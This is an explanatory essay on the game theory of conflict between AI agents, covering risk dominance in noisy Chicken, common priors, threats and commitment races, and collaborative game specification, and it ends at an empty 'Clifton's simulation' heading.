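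Yildiz defines risk dominance in *Global Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides, by how confident each player needs to be. Suppose winning is worth 2 to player 1 and 1 to player 2. In the equilibrium where player 1 wins, player 1 should go straight if it is at least 80% sure that player 2 will swerve, and player 2 should swerve if it thinks there is at least a 10% chance that player 1 will go straight. These requirements total 90%. In the equilibrium where player 2 wins, the requirements are 90% for player 2 and 20% for player 1, for a total of 110%. An equilibrium is risk-dominant if the total is below 100%, so here player 1 wins. In Chicken with Baliga and Sjöström's payoffs, the side with more to gain always goes straight and the other swerves.

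*Monotone Global Games* (Hoffmann and Sabarwal, 2018) illustrates the argument with this version of Chicken. Suppose both players know that winning is worth 1 to player 2, but each has only a slightly noisy reading of player 1's gain. Above 10, player 1 always goes straight, so player 2 swerves if its reading is comfortably above 10. If player 1's reading is 9.9, it should go straight unless it is more than 99% sure that player 2 will too. Player 2 may well have a reading above 10 and swerve, so player 1 also goes straight at 9.9. Player 2 can work this out, so it swerves at slightly lower readings than before, which in turn leads player 1 to go straight at lower readings, and so on.

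The argument can stop only at a pair of readings, one border for each player, where neither player is confident enough to continue. If player 1's gain is g, player 1 needs a confidence of 1 - g/10 that player 2 will swerve in order to go straight, and player 2 needs a confidence of 0.1 that player 1 will go straight in order to swerve. Carlsson and van Damme showed that, with evenly spread noise and a flat prior, the two players' confidence at such a pair of borders adds up to 1. If the borders coincide, each player is 50% sure that the other's reading lies above its border. If one border is higher, one player gains as much confidence as the other loses. The argument can therefore stop only where 1 - g/10 + 0.1 is at least 1, which means where g is no more than 1, player 2's own gain. Player 1 therefore wins whenever it has more to gain than player 2, even by a little, provided the noise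 is small compared with the difference. If the possible games also include some in which player 1 always swerves, the same argument works upwards from those games and shows that player 2 wins when player 1 has less to gain.

When one side has a clear advantage, agents following Clifton's default policies aim for the same outcome. The difference appears close to a tie. Suppose the agents in noisy Chicken allow for each other's errors, the errors are normally distributed, and neither agent has any prior reason to expect one prize rather than another. In one equilibrium, player 1 goes straight if its reading of its own prize is above 1, while player 2 goes straight only if its reading of player 1's prize is at least 1.8 standard deviations below 1. At that threshold, player 2 thinks there is a 10% chance that player 1 will go straight, which is the most risk it should take.

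With these cutoffs, the agents crash in 1.7% of plays at an exact tie, and in no more than 3.3% whatever the true prize is. Near the tie, the most common outcome is that both swerve, which happens in up to two thirds of plays and doesn't reduce their total payoff in the running example. With a crash payoff of -100, the crash rate never exceeds 0.25%. These agents estimate the payoffs no more accurately than Clifton's do, but they crash less because each swerves when its estimate is near the tie, giving up the prize rather than risking a crash.

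The argument for a unique equilibrium in a global game requires both players to think it possible that one of them prefers the same action whatever the other does. It therefore doesn't apply to agents who are certain that they are playing ordinary Chicken. The prior can also matter more than the theorem suggests, as Yildiz shows for a game in which two partners decide whether to invest and each wants to match the other. If the readings are much more precise than the prior, the partners follow risk dominance. But even if both the noise in the readings and the uncertainty in the prior are tiny, the cutoff can lie anywhere in the range where both outcomes are possible, depending on where the prior is centred.

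Adding agents makes the conditions stricter. For two players, Hoffmann and Sabarwal need the two confidence requirements to total less than 1, but with more players each requirement must be below 1 divided by the number of players. With three players the limit is one third, so the player who needed 80% confidence in the example above would not meet it. They note that Morris and Shin found a game in which players want to do the opposite of each other and the method yields no unique outcome. By their account, Harrison and Jara-Moroni (2016) solved the case of many players with two actions each, where only the combined behaviour of the others matters, under further assumptions about which extreme situations are possible. Hoffmann and Sabarwal also show that their condition is less strict if a player treats groups of opponents as having the same reading. Copies of one underlying model might have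 nearly the same reading.

### When the stakes rise and fall together

So far, an agent could infer nothing about its rival's h from its own. But two agents competing for the same resource will often both have a high h, because the resource is valuable, or both have a low one. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of an oil field of uncertain value. They find that this kind of correlation always makes a unique equilibrium less likely in Chicken.

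The spiral starts with agents near the ends of the range of h. An agent with an h just above 0 backs down if it fears meeting a rival that always goes straight. If the two agents' stakes are closely related, it expects its rival to have a low h too, so it has little to fear. An agent with an h just below 10 would go straight if it thought its rival might always swerve, but it expects the rival to have a high h. Neither agent therefore sets off the chain of reasoning that would determine what everyone else does. Baliga and Sjöström (2007) observed in an earlier draft, *Unique Equilibria in Conflict Games with Incomplete Information*, that negative correlation would strengthen the escalation, since an agent with a low h would then expect to meet a rival with a high one.

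In the stag hunt, where each player wants to match the other's action, correlation has opposing effects on the likelihood of multiple equilibria. It makes them more likely by concentrating an agent's beliefs about its rival around its own h, but less likely by making a less hostile agent less afraid. In Chicken, both effects make multiple equilibria more likely. The condition for uniqueness is then that the density of the rival's h, plus the rate at which a rise in an agent's own h lowers the chance that the rival's h is below any given level, stays below 1/(c - d).

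Suppose each agent's h equals a common value plus a private deviation of up to e in either direction, all uniformly distributed. Baliga and Sjöström show that there is a unique equilibrium if e is more than 2(c - d), which is 20 in the running example. If e is below (c - d)/8 (1.25 in the example) and the agents are otherwise alike, there are several equilibria.

In one equilibrium with e equal to 1, player 1 goes straight if its h is above 5. Player 2 goes straight if its h is between 0 and 5 or above 10, and swerves if it is between 5 and 10. It looks very odd for player 2 to swerve when it has more to gain, but this makes sense given its beliefs about player 1. At an h of 6, player 2 puts the chance that player 1's h is above 5 at 7/8, so going straight would earn it 2.75 less than swerving. At an h of 4, it puts that chance at 1/8, so going straight earns it 2.75 more. In effect, the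 agents have a convention that player 1 wins valuable prizes and player 2 wins modest ones. The opposite convention is also an equilibrium, and the agents can't work out from the payoffs which one to follow.

This is consistent with van Damme and Carlsson, who obtained a single outcome by making the noise very small, because their argument needs one player to have a real advantage. When both agents' stakes equal the same common value plus a small deviation, every encounter is nearly a tie, and neither outcome risk-dominates the other by much. Agents whose developers want the same thing to about the same degree are in this position, and better information about each other's stakes doesn't help them.

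### How a known advantage grows

A publicly known difference between the agents can determine which one swerves. Suppose the range is wide again, but both agents know that player 2's h lies between -4 and 8 instead of -5 and 7. Player 2 then has only 1 more to gain on average. If player 1 didn't react, player 2 would go straight about 8 percentage points more often. But player 1 reacts by swerving more, which leads player 2 to go straight even more often, and so on. In equilibrium, player 2 goes straight 59% of the time and player 1 only 9%, compared with 32% each when their ranges were the same. The crash rate falls from 10% to 5%. If player 2's advantage is 1.4 instead of 1, player 1 always swerves and there are no crashes.

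An even smaller difference is enough when the stakes are closely correlated. Baliga and Sjöström show that if player 2's known advantage is more than 2e, and the range of possible stakes extends far enough in both directions, there is a unique equilibrium in which player 2 goes straight whenever its h is positive and player 1 does so only when its h is above 10. With e equal to 0.1, player 2 wins every encounter between opportunists if its advantage is just over 0.2. In the stag hunt, the less hostile player may instead be the more aggressive one because it feels more threatened.

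This is efficient but hardly fair. An agent with a public reputation for valuing victory slightly more than its rivals do would win nearly every contest with them, so each developer has reason to cultivate that reputation for its agent, whether or not it is true. The calculation takes the reputation as given.

### What the agents must have in common

All of these equilibria depend on a common prior. Baliga and Sjöström assume that each player knows everything about the game except the other's private component of h, and knows how that component is distributed. Carlsson and van Damme's players likewise know how chance selects the game and how large the errors in their readings can be. Agents from different developers may not agree on any of these things.

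Open disagreement need not prevent a game from having a unique equilibrium. *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (Kuhle, 2013) studies a game in which very many players decide whether to attack a status quo, such as a currency's fixed exchange rate, which falls if enough of them attack. Each player has its own prior about how strong the status quo is and gets a private reading of that strength. Everyone knows how the priors are distributed. If the priors' means have a standard deviation above about 0.4, on a scale where 1 is the strength needed to withstand an attack by everyone, the game has a unique equilibrium of the kind Kuhle considers, however accurate the private readings are. Wide disagreement leaves fewer players with moderate views, whose choices depend most on what they expect others to do.

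Kuhle's players want to act together, so his result doesn't carry over directly to Chicken. But a wide spread of h has a similar effect in Baliga and Sjöström's model, because it leaves fewer agents close to any given cutoff. In both models, the players know how widely they differ.

Hidden disagreement is much more dangerous. Suppose both agents' h actually lies between -5 and 7, but each believes that its rival's lies between -6 and 6 and that both of them know this. Each then thinks it has a known advantage of 1, goes straight 55% of the time and expects the rival to do so only 5% of the time. They crash in 30% of plays, three times as often as with a correct common prior and more often than Clifton's agents. A small mutual misjudgement leads to frequent crashes here through the same feedback that lets a small known advantage produce a peaceful outcome. Neither agent has reasoned incorrectly,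 so checking their reasoning would not reveal the problem.

The agents must also be able to reason from the prior, and each must expect the other to do so. Solving for the cutoff in the running example takes one line of arithmetic, which a developer could do before deployment. Ruling out strategies one step at a time gives the same answer but takes longer. In the wide range, each round shrinks the remaining uncertainty about the rival's chance of going straight by only a sixth, so an agent needs about two dozen rounds to estimate that chance to within one percentage point. Each round assumes that the rival has completed the one before.

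The right cutoff is different against a rival that stops early in reasoning about the other's uncertainty, or never starts. Against one of Clifton's default-policy agents, which go straight half the time, the right cutoff in the running example is 5. An agent whose h lies between 0.5 and 1.5 should then always swerve, although it should sometimes go straight against a rival that uses the equilibrium cutoff. An agent that can't tell which kind of rival it faces must also assign a probability to each kind, and its rival would have to know those probabilities.

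## Mistaken beliefs about threats and commitments

In Chicken, the best reply to a rival that has already committed to going straight is to swerve, so every agent would like others to believe it has made that commitment. Clifton's *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* uses a simple threat to show how agents with different beliefs about commitment can end up in the worst outcome, even if each reasons correctly from its own beliefs.

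### A threat that both sides misjudge

In Clifton's example, a threatener demands resources from a target and says it will do something dire if the target refuses. Some threateners can commit to carrying out the threat, while others can only bluff, and the target cannot tell which kind it faces. Both sides are worst off if the threatener carries out the threat.

Suppose the target loses 10 if it gives in and 100 if the threat is carried out. (Clifton uses symbols instead of numbers.) If the target assigns probability p to the threatener being the binding kind, it expects to lose 100p by refusing, so it should give in when p is above 0.1. This is the same threshold as for swerving in the running example.

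A threatener that can bind itself will do so only if it expects the target to give in, so it has to estimate how likely the target thinks it is that the threat will be carried out. Suppose the threatener's estimate is 0.2, but the target actually believes the probability is 0.05. The threatener reasons that the target expects to lose 20 by refusing and only 10 by giving in, so it binds itself and makes the threat. But the target expects to lose only 5 by refusing, so it refuses. The threatener then carries out the threat, and the target loses 100.

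If the threatener makes the opposite mistake, for example by putting the target's belief at 0.05 when it is 0.2, the threatener never binds itself and no disaster follows. A large error is also harmless if the estimate and the actual belief are on the same side of the 0.1 threshold, such as 0.2 and 0.9. Disaster occurs only if the target's belief is below 0.1 and the threatener's estimate of it is above 0.1.

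A common prior rules this out by making the two figures equal. If both are 0.2, the threatener binds itself and the target gives in. If both are 0.05, the threatener doesn't bind itself. But at 0.2 the target avoids the worst outcome only by giving up 10 whenever someone threatens it, so a common prior can prevent disasters and still leave the target open to extortion.

The agents can't just report their beliefs and average them, because the target would understate its own to discourage threats. Clifton suggests that developers could agree in advance on a way to measure how well a probability fits the data that both agents have seen. In a high-stakes encounter, both agents would then adopt the probability that fits best, even if their designs had little else in common. He left open how the agents would decide when to use this procedure, but speculated that a threatener might want to use it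 if it thought its estimate of the target's belief could be badly wrong. The developers would have to agree on the measure, and a developer that expected its agent to receive more threats than it made would prefer a measure that tended to produce low probabilities.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for a newsletter on AI alignment, commented that the problem came from not knowing one's partner. He thought that a wrong guess about the partner could lead to arbitrarily large losses, but that it would often be enough for one of the two agents to know the other. The example supports his view, because a threatener that knew the target's belief was 0.05 would not have made the threat, whatever its own prior was.

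Clifton agreed that ignorance of one's partner was the issue, but replied that developers can in principle arrange for their agents to know their partners by coordinating on the relevant parts of their designs. He also thought the formal version was useful because it shows that Bayesian reasoning does not solve the problem. The two descriptions differ mainly in the remedies they suggest, which are agents that can cope with a wide range of partners in Shah's case and agreements between developers before deployment in Clifton's. A threatener built to cope with a wide range of partners would allow for error in its estimate of the target's belief, and would commit to its threat only if it was confident that the target would give in.

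### Why more data may not help

*Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) explains why agents might not correct their mistakes even after observing each other for a long time. A model of an agent is unidentifiable if a different model predicts exactly the same observations, so that no amount of data can separate the two. Weak identifiability is the more general problem that a limited amount of data may not separate models well.

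Clifton's example is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a pot of money. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. In experiments, people often reject low offers. They may dislike unfair treatment, or they may want a reputation for rejecting such offers in case they play again. Clifton models both motives. When an offer is below 40% of the pot, resentment reduces the responder's payoff from accepting by F, and rejecting brings an expected future benefit of I. The responder therefore accepts a low offer only if it is larger than F + I.

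In one model of the responder, F is 0.15 and I is 0.05, and in the other the values are swapped. Both models predict that the responder will accept offers above 20% and reject offers below 20%, so watching even a million rounds won't change the odds a proposer assigns to the two models.

Now suppose the proposer plays the responder once, and both know there will be no further rounds. Reputation no longer matters, so the responder will reject offers below 15% if the first model is correct and below 5% if the second is. In Clifton's example the first model is correct, but the proposer starts out 90% confident in the second. It expects to get 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 of the pot by offering just over 5%, compared with a certain 0.85 by offering just over 15%. So it makes the lower offer, the responder rejects it, and both get nothing.

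A proposer that thought the two models equally likely would have offered 15% and made a deal. It has to give the wrong model a probability above about 89% before it makes the offer that fails, and Clifton says that he chose the prior to produce a bad outcome. But more rounds of the same kind would never correct that prior.

A threatener that can bind itself to carry out its threats and one that can only bluff behave identically as long as their targets give in. A long record of successful threats therefore doesn't show the next target what either would do after a refusal. Similarly, if an agent has gone straight in every past game of Chicken and its rivals have always swerved, it may be committed to going straight, or it may have correctly predicted that they would swerve.

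Clifton gives two reasons why identification is especially hard when the subject is another strategic agent. First, there are more models to consider, because the other agent's behaviour depends on its own model of its partners, which may include their models of it. Second, agents sometimes deliberately conceal what kind they are, as when a responder who doesn't care about fairness rejects low offers to look as if it does.

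A different experiment, with an offer of 10% in a round that was clearly the last, could distinguish the two models of the responder, because the first predicts a rejection and the second an acceptance. Developers could learn from similar tests of AI agents if the agents behave in tests as they do elsewhere. Clifton suggests choosing the agents' priors carefully and having agents average over many models that fit the data instead of relying on one. The first suggestion raises the prior selection problem again, and the second may require more computation than a realistic agent has available.

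### Why the better-informed side stays silent

An agent that can't tell from observation what another agent will do could ask it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states don't do this before they fight. War is costly, so under broad conditions some settlement exists that both sides would prefer to war. States that have misjudged each other could find that settlement by sharing what they know. Lack of information therefore can't explain a war by itself, and a full explanation must include whatever stops the states from sharing it.

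In Fearon's model, state A seizes some territory, and state B then either accepts the loss or goes to war. A doesn't know how bad a war would be for B. Before A moves, B can announce what it would fight for. If the announcement is cheap talk, meaning that it doesn't directly affect either side's payoffs, binds no one and can't be checked, A learns nothing from it. If A seized less after a tough announcement, B would make one even if it had no intention of fighting. In any equilibrium where A doesn't choose at random, the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

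Fearon found both sides of this problem in the crisis of July 1914. Russia warned that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia, but German leaders discounted the warning because Russia would have had reason to give it even if it was bluffing. Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor hid how strongly Germany supported Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. The British foreign secretary may not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning, and by then it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

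A state may also stay silent because the truth would help its opponent. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's odds at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its own army had improved. Japanese leaders were willing to compromise and might have gained from correcting Russia's estimate. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its army, and revealing its war plans would have reduced Japan's chance of winning.

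States can make their statements more believable by backing them with expensive actions, such as mobilising troops. Such a signal is informative only if a less determined state would be unwilling to send it. Actions that create a real risk of war easily meet this condition, so an honest signal of resolve can itself make war more likely.

Fearon and Clifton disagree about where conflicting beliefs come from. Fearon follows John Harsanyi's principle that fully rational agents with the same information must have the same beliefs, so he attributes differences to private information or limited reasoning ability. On this view, agents that shared everything they knew would have no prior selection problem, but Clifton allows for many reasonable priors. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* suggests that even arbitrarily capable agents might start from different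 priors and so make incompatible demands. If Clifton is right, honest disclosure would remove only part of the disagreement.

AI agents may be able to prove claims that a government could only assert, for example by letting others inspect their code. Proof works well when the agent with the hidden information wants it known. In one equilibrium of the earlier reinforced-car example, every crash occurred because player 1 went straight against a reinforced car. If the car's owner could prove that it was reinforced, player 1 would swerve, avoiding those crashes. An owner who offered no proof would reveal that the car was ordinary.

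In the threat example, proof would also prevent the disaster, but it would leave the target worse off. Threateners that could bind themselves would prove it, and the target would pay them every time, even if its initial belief was 0.05. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that when agents can read each other's decision procedures, aggressive commitments may become more credible and therefore more attractive.

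Proof of this kind would not have helped Japan in 1904, because the information was valuable only while it was secret. Di Giovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, consider agents that are transparent to each other and can attach conditions to what they disclose. Such an agent could in principle reveal its plans only to a partner whose commitments prevented it from exploiting them. Even with full disclosure, however, each of two ordinary drivers would still have a reason to commit first.

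### Committing before seeing

Suppose two AIs each want a larger share of some resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Checking whether the other has done this takes time. If each AI locks in its demand before it sees the other's, the demands add up to 120% and neither can back down. This can happen even if both AIs know each other's payoffs and each correctly reads the other's commitment once it can see it.

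*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) quotes a similar case that the economist Thomas Schelling described in 1960. A buyer and a seller haggle over a house by letter. A final offer binds the signer immediately, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. If both sign final offers at different prices before either letter arrives, there is no sale.

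How often both agents commit depends on how long verification takes relative to the spread of their commitment times. For example, suppose each agent plans to commit at a random time during the same day, unless it has already seen that the other has done so. If verification takes an hour, both will commit in about 8% of cases. If both try to commit first by choosing a random time within the first two hours, the figure rises to 75%. Faster verification makes double commitment less likely, but the agents can cancel out this benefit by rushing to commit.

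Baliga and Sjöström describe a model by Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) in which two bargainers can each try to commit to a demand. Trying slightly lowers a bargainer's payoff, and the attempt may fail. In the only equilibrium, both try to commit to the most extreme demand, so if attempts nearly always succeed, the bargainers almost never reach agreement.

In the running example, however, the severity of a crash can deter agents from committing to going straight at the same time, as long as each knows that the other is trying to commit. By committing, an agent gains 1 if its rival's attempt fails, but loses 9 if the attempt succeeds, because the agent then crashes instead of swerving. Committing is therefore worthwhile only if the rival's attempts succeed less than 10% of the time.

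### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that some agents will be under pressure to commit before they have thought carefully. He was concerned with agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to credible threats, even unprovoked ones. Kokotajlo called these agents both "bullies" and "cowards". When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out its steering wheel wins, because the other will then swerve.

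In the running example, an agent that waits and lets its rival commit first gets -1. If it commits now, it gets +1, or -10 if the rival has already committed unseen. An agent that is sure to lose by waiting should therefore commit as long as the chance of an unseen commitment is below 2 in 11, or about 18%. Both agents would be better off if they both learned more before committing, but an agent that waits to learn more may let its rival commit first.

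Being first, in Kokotajlo's sense, depends on what other agents know as well as on timing. An agent gives way to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses, so a commitment nobody knows about has no influence. Agents can therefore come into conflict years after committing. In his example, two AIs modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard formulas for a fair division. The first maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the second gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. When the AIs eventually meet, each treats the other's reasonable request as bullying, and their commitments force them into war.

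Kokotajlo argued that even capable agents might not foresee this problem and choose better commitments, because they would be under pressure to commit before they had worked out which commitments were better. In response to the objection that people seldom carry out ruinous threats, he said that an AI could bind itself by altering its code and might be able to prove this much more easily than a person could prove a commitment. He also thought that concern for reputation might restrain AIs less than it restrains people. He was not certain that the problem was serious and did not claim that disaster was the default outcome. He later accepted that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle such cases safely, but he was not confident that the systems people build would be like that.

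### The phase before bargaining

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes a model in which agents need not choose between committing rashly and giving in to whoever commits first. Two agents, Alice and Bob, dispute a resource. Each eventually commits to a program, a procedure that takes information about the other agent's program as input and decides what to demand and what to do if bargaining fails. T is the moment at which each agent knows which single program the other has committed to.

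After T, the programs exchange credible reports of their demands and of what they will do if there is no deal. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. If the programs lock in incompatible demands, such as 50% for Alice and 70% for Bob, each agent follows its no-deal policy, which may be to leave the resource alone or to fight.

Commitments can be conditional. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept. Otherwise it insists on at least half, and fights if the two programs disagree. Bob therefore can't make Alice's program concede just by committing first, but the programs can still end up fighting if he has committed to demanding 70%.

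Before T, an agent can take three kinds of action. It can commit, perhaps only partly, for example by ruling out any share below 50% or by handing later decisions to a successor that follows a particular decision theory. It can open or close channels through which it learns about the other agent's commitments, such as a server that both agents trust. It can also prepare by thinking longer or by developing better ways to make and verify commitments.

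An agent might block news of the other's commitments to discourage the other from committing early. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she has committed to it. In the meantime, Bob might commit to a high demand, hoping that she will see it and give way. If she shows him that she won't receive news of his commitments until her own is ready, he no longer has that reason to commit early. Similarly, a driver in a game of Chicken could put on a blindfold so that a rival gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel. The tactic is risky because Bob might do the same, and both may then commit to incompatible programs without seeing each other's.

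DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that there is no private information in Fearon's sense. He expects both assumptions to fail in reality, but doubts that dropping them would change which measures against conflict are most promising. The model also leaves out reputation and the choices of human developers. It shows how bargaining could fail without private information, but it can't be used to estimate how much private information would add to the risk.

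He does not assume that the agents play a Nash equilibrium. The usual justification for that assumption is that each agent correctly predicts the other. Before T, the agents may have poorly calibrated beliefs about each other's commitments, and after T they can't change their own. Two locked-in demands for 60% are not an equilibrium, because either agent would rather have asked for 40% than fight. An analyst who assumed that agents always play a pure equilibrium would therefore rule out this collision.

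DiGiovanni's follow-up, *Taboo "equilibrium"* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026), proposes asking what beliefs AI bargainers would plausibly have about each other and which commitments they would expect to have good consequences. This approach is harder to turn into predictions, because someone has to specify the beliefs. Equilibrium analysis can explain some crashes, since they occur in mixed and Bayesian equilibria, but mistaken beliefs can add many more, as in the earlier example where each agent wrongly believed that it had a small known advantage.

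### When a costlier conflict invites more challenges

In the cutoff equilibria described earlier, a worse crash made agents more careful. Those agents could only swerve or go straight, so a worse crash did not change the prize for winning. If agents can choose how much to demand, a worse conflict also lets them demand more. In the threat example, a target with a belief of 0.2 will accept a demand of up to 20 to avoid a loss of 100, but up to 200 to avoid a loss of 1,000.

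Baliga and Sjöström built this effect into a game about a disputed territory. Each player starts with a share and can either leave things as they are or challenge, which irrevocably commits them to taking a larger share. If only one player challenges, the other sees the claim and either concedes or fights. If both challenge, they fight, and the winner takes everything. Challenging also brings a player a separate loss or gain, whose size the other player doesn't know. A government may gain, for example, if looking tough wins it support at home.

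A challenger's best claim is the largest one the other side would concede. The table applies the published model's equilibrium condition to a simplified case in which evenly matched players start with half the territory each. Moving first gives no advantage, and every part of the territory is equally valuable, whereas in the published model each additional part is worth less than the last. The private cost of a challenge is equally likely to be anywhere between -0.6 and 0.6, where the whole territory is worth 1.

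| Cost of conflict to each player | Largest claim the other concedes | Chance that a player challenges | Chance of conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 60% | 54% | 29% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 65% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 50% | 25% |

If fighting lowers a player's payoff by 0.1, it expects 0.4 from a fight (half the territory minus 0.1), so it will accept any claim that leaves it at least 40%. If fighting lowers its payoff by 0.3, it will accept as little as 20%. The gain from challenging a player that stays put therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

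A challenger's claim leaves a player who doesn't challenge exactly as well off as if it had fought. A greater loss from conflict therefore hurts that player as much as it hurts a challenger who meets another challenger, so it doesn't deter challenges. In the first three rows, a player who expects the other to challenge expects the same from fighting as from conceding, apart from the private loss from challenging. The loss from conflict affects its choice only by increasing the prize for challenging a player who stays put.

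Once the cost of conflict reaches 0.5, the other side will concede everything, so the prize can't grow any further. Raising the cost further makes fighting worse than conceding, so challenges become rarer. Baliga and Sjöström proved that between evenly matched players, the risk of conflict rises with its cost until the sum of that cost and any increase in the chance of winning from moving first reaches one half, and then falls. In the table, doubling the cost from 0.5 to 1 reduces the chance of conflict from 42% to 25%, but the average loss from fighting rises from 0.21 to 0.25 per player.

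They suggest that this may help explain why the Cold War had so many provocations, when a direct war would have been catastrophic. In their reading, Khrushchev supported the Cuban revolution in 1960 because he was convinced the United States would back down rather than risk a major war. Their example of both sides challenging is the border dispute between China and India. From 1958, both countries moved forces into remote areas that each claimed. Neither wanted a war, but neither could back down, and they fought one in 1962.

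Whether a worse crash will restrain AI agents depends partly on whether they can adjust their demands and on what their developers do beforehand. In the challenge game, a player that reduces its losses from conflict will concede less, so others have less to gain by challenging it. When conflict is damaging enough for the game to resemble Chicken, this player also becomes more willing to challenge, which makes its rival more cautious. Baliga and Sjöström predict that players will then invest more in protection, such as missile defences, than they would if their rivals did not react. A developer that made its agent better able to survive a crash would gain both advantages, and its rivals would have the same reason to do so.

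## Agreeing on a common model before acting

In noisy Chicken, the agents crash because each acts on a model that the other can't see. In collaborative game specification (CGS), they first agree on a common model, and then both follow a solution to it. Clifton proposed CGS in 2021 as a family of techniques and illustrated it with noisy Chicken. He noted that other remedies for bargaining failure also seem to need a common model, since agents would struggle to agree on how to solve a game before agreeing on what the game is. For example, the main result of *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* covers only games in which all the agents know each other's payoffs, although the post describes extending it to other games as straightforward.

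### The procedure step by step

Each agent first reports its private model to the other, truthfully or not. Each then decides whether to accept the other's report. If both accept, they combine the two reports into one model, and each plays its part in a solution of that model. If either refuses, both fall back on their default policies.

In Clifton's version for noisy Chicken, the agents average the two payoff tables they report. They then play whichever Nash equilibrium of the averaged table has the highest total payoff. Without the reports, each agent would apply the same rule to its own table. The reports are cheap talk, so neither agent can check what the other says.

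Suppose agent 1 overestimates player 1's prize by 0.6 and agent 2 underestimates it by 0.2. By default, both go straight and crash. If they report their estimates honestly, the average of their estimates is 0.2 too high. In the averaged table, the payoffs total 0.2 if player 1 wins and 0 if player 2 wins, so player 1 goes straight and player 2 swerves.

Nothing forces player 2 to keep this agreement, but swerving is its best response if it expects player 1 to go straight. Unless the errors are very large, both pure equilibria of the averaged table are also equilibria of the true game, so neither agent gains by deviating alone from the one they agree on.

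Averaging also makes the choice of winner more accurate, because the average of two independent errors of standard deviation s has a standard deviation of about 0.7s. If winning is really worth s more to player 1 than to player 2, honest agents using CGS let player 1 win 92% of the time and never crash, provided they accept each other's reports. Under the default policies, player 1 won 71% of the time and the agents crashed in 13% of plays.

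Bringing the agents' models close together without making them identical would not help at a tie in noisy Chicken, because the default policies crash just as often when the errors are tiny. In *Game-to-Real Gap*, Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) found a similar sensitivity in a very different class of games. Their players choose an amount, such as how much to invest, rather than one of two actions, and each player's best amount depends on an outside shock and on what its neighbours in a network do. Each player solves its own conjectured version of the game and carries out its own part of the solution. The "game-to-real gap" is the difference between the cost a player incurs and the cost it predicted.

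Ferguson and colleagues prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large for every player, no matter how little the players' estimates of the shocks or of the network differ. The most exposed games include those where the players are arranged in a ring and each responds almost one for one to its neighbour. It is also not obvious which disagreements matter most. In their numerical experiments, disagreeing with a player who was central to the network by a standard measure did not necessarily do much damage. This is a reason for agents to act on exactly the same model, as CGS requires, instead of trying to remove only the differences that look important.

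### The incentive to shade a report

Player 2 can do better by lying. In the example above, suppose it reports an error of -0.7 instead of -0.2. The average of +0.6 and -0.7 is -0.05, so the averaged table now favours player 2, and player 1 must swerve. Player 2's payoff rises from -1 to +1, and player 1's falls by the same amount. To player 1, the report looks like an honest one from an agent with a large error.

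*Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how far players exaggerate when a mechanism averages their reports. Each player has a target and wants the average to be as close to it as possible. If the targets all differ and everyone knows them, then in every pure equilibrium all players except at most one report the lowest or highest number allowed. For example, suppose two players with targets of 0.2 and 0.4 can report any number from 0 to 1. The first reports 0 and the second reports 0.8, so the average is 0.4, the second player's target.

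When the targets are private, each player exaggerates by a factor of 1 divided by its weight in the average, up to the limit. Two players with equal weights exaggerate by a factor of 2. If their targets are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a player whose target is below 0.25 reports 0 and one whose target is above 0.75 reports 1, so half of all players report an extreme. Giving a player less weight because its reports seem unreliable would make it exaggerate more.

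The temptation to exaggerate is stronger in Chicken than in the model of Li and colleagues. A player in their model can overshoot its target, which limits how much it exaggerates when the targets are private. An agent in noisy Chicken cares only about whether the average is above or below zero, so it never has too much influence. The closest match is an extension of their model in which players want to move the average as far as possible in their own direction. Each player's best report is then the most extreme one, whatever the others do.

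Some aggregation rules remove the incentive to lie. Li and colleagues cite a 1980 result by Hervé Moulin, which covers players who each have one favourite value and like others less the further they are from it. For such players, the rules that make honesty safe take the median of the reports and some fixed numbers. With two agents, the rule could be to take the median of their reports and zero. But in Chicken, player 1 would always report a very high number and player 2 a very low one, so the median would always be zero, whatever the agents know.

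### Refusing suspicious reports

Clifton proposes that each agent reject any report that is too far from its own model, since a large gap is evidence of lying. A player who distorts its report then risks a rejection, which would leave both players with the default policies and perhaps lead to a crash.

He cites two precedents for keeping cheap talk honest in this way, a 1988 paper by Robert Gibbons on arbitration and Morrow (1994), *Modeling the forms of international cooperation*. Morrow studied states that must choose how to cooperate when each has limited information about which arrangement would serve it best. They have an informational problem, because they would gain by pooling what they know, and a distributional problem, because they may want different arrangements. Morrow concluded that the two problems interfere with each other, and that arrangements for cooperating can deal with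 one but not both. The reports in CGS have to deal with both, since the same number that pools the agents' information also determines who swerves.

Agents that could prove what their private models contain would not need to threaten refusal. Clifton says verification would be preferable where possible, and cites a 1994 paper by Hyun Song Shin on settings where players can verifiably disclose some of their private beliefs.

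### Clifton's simulation

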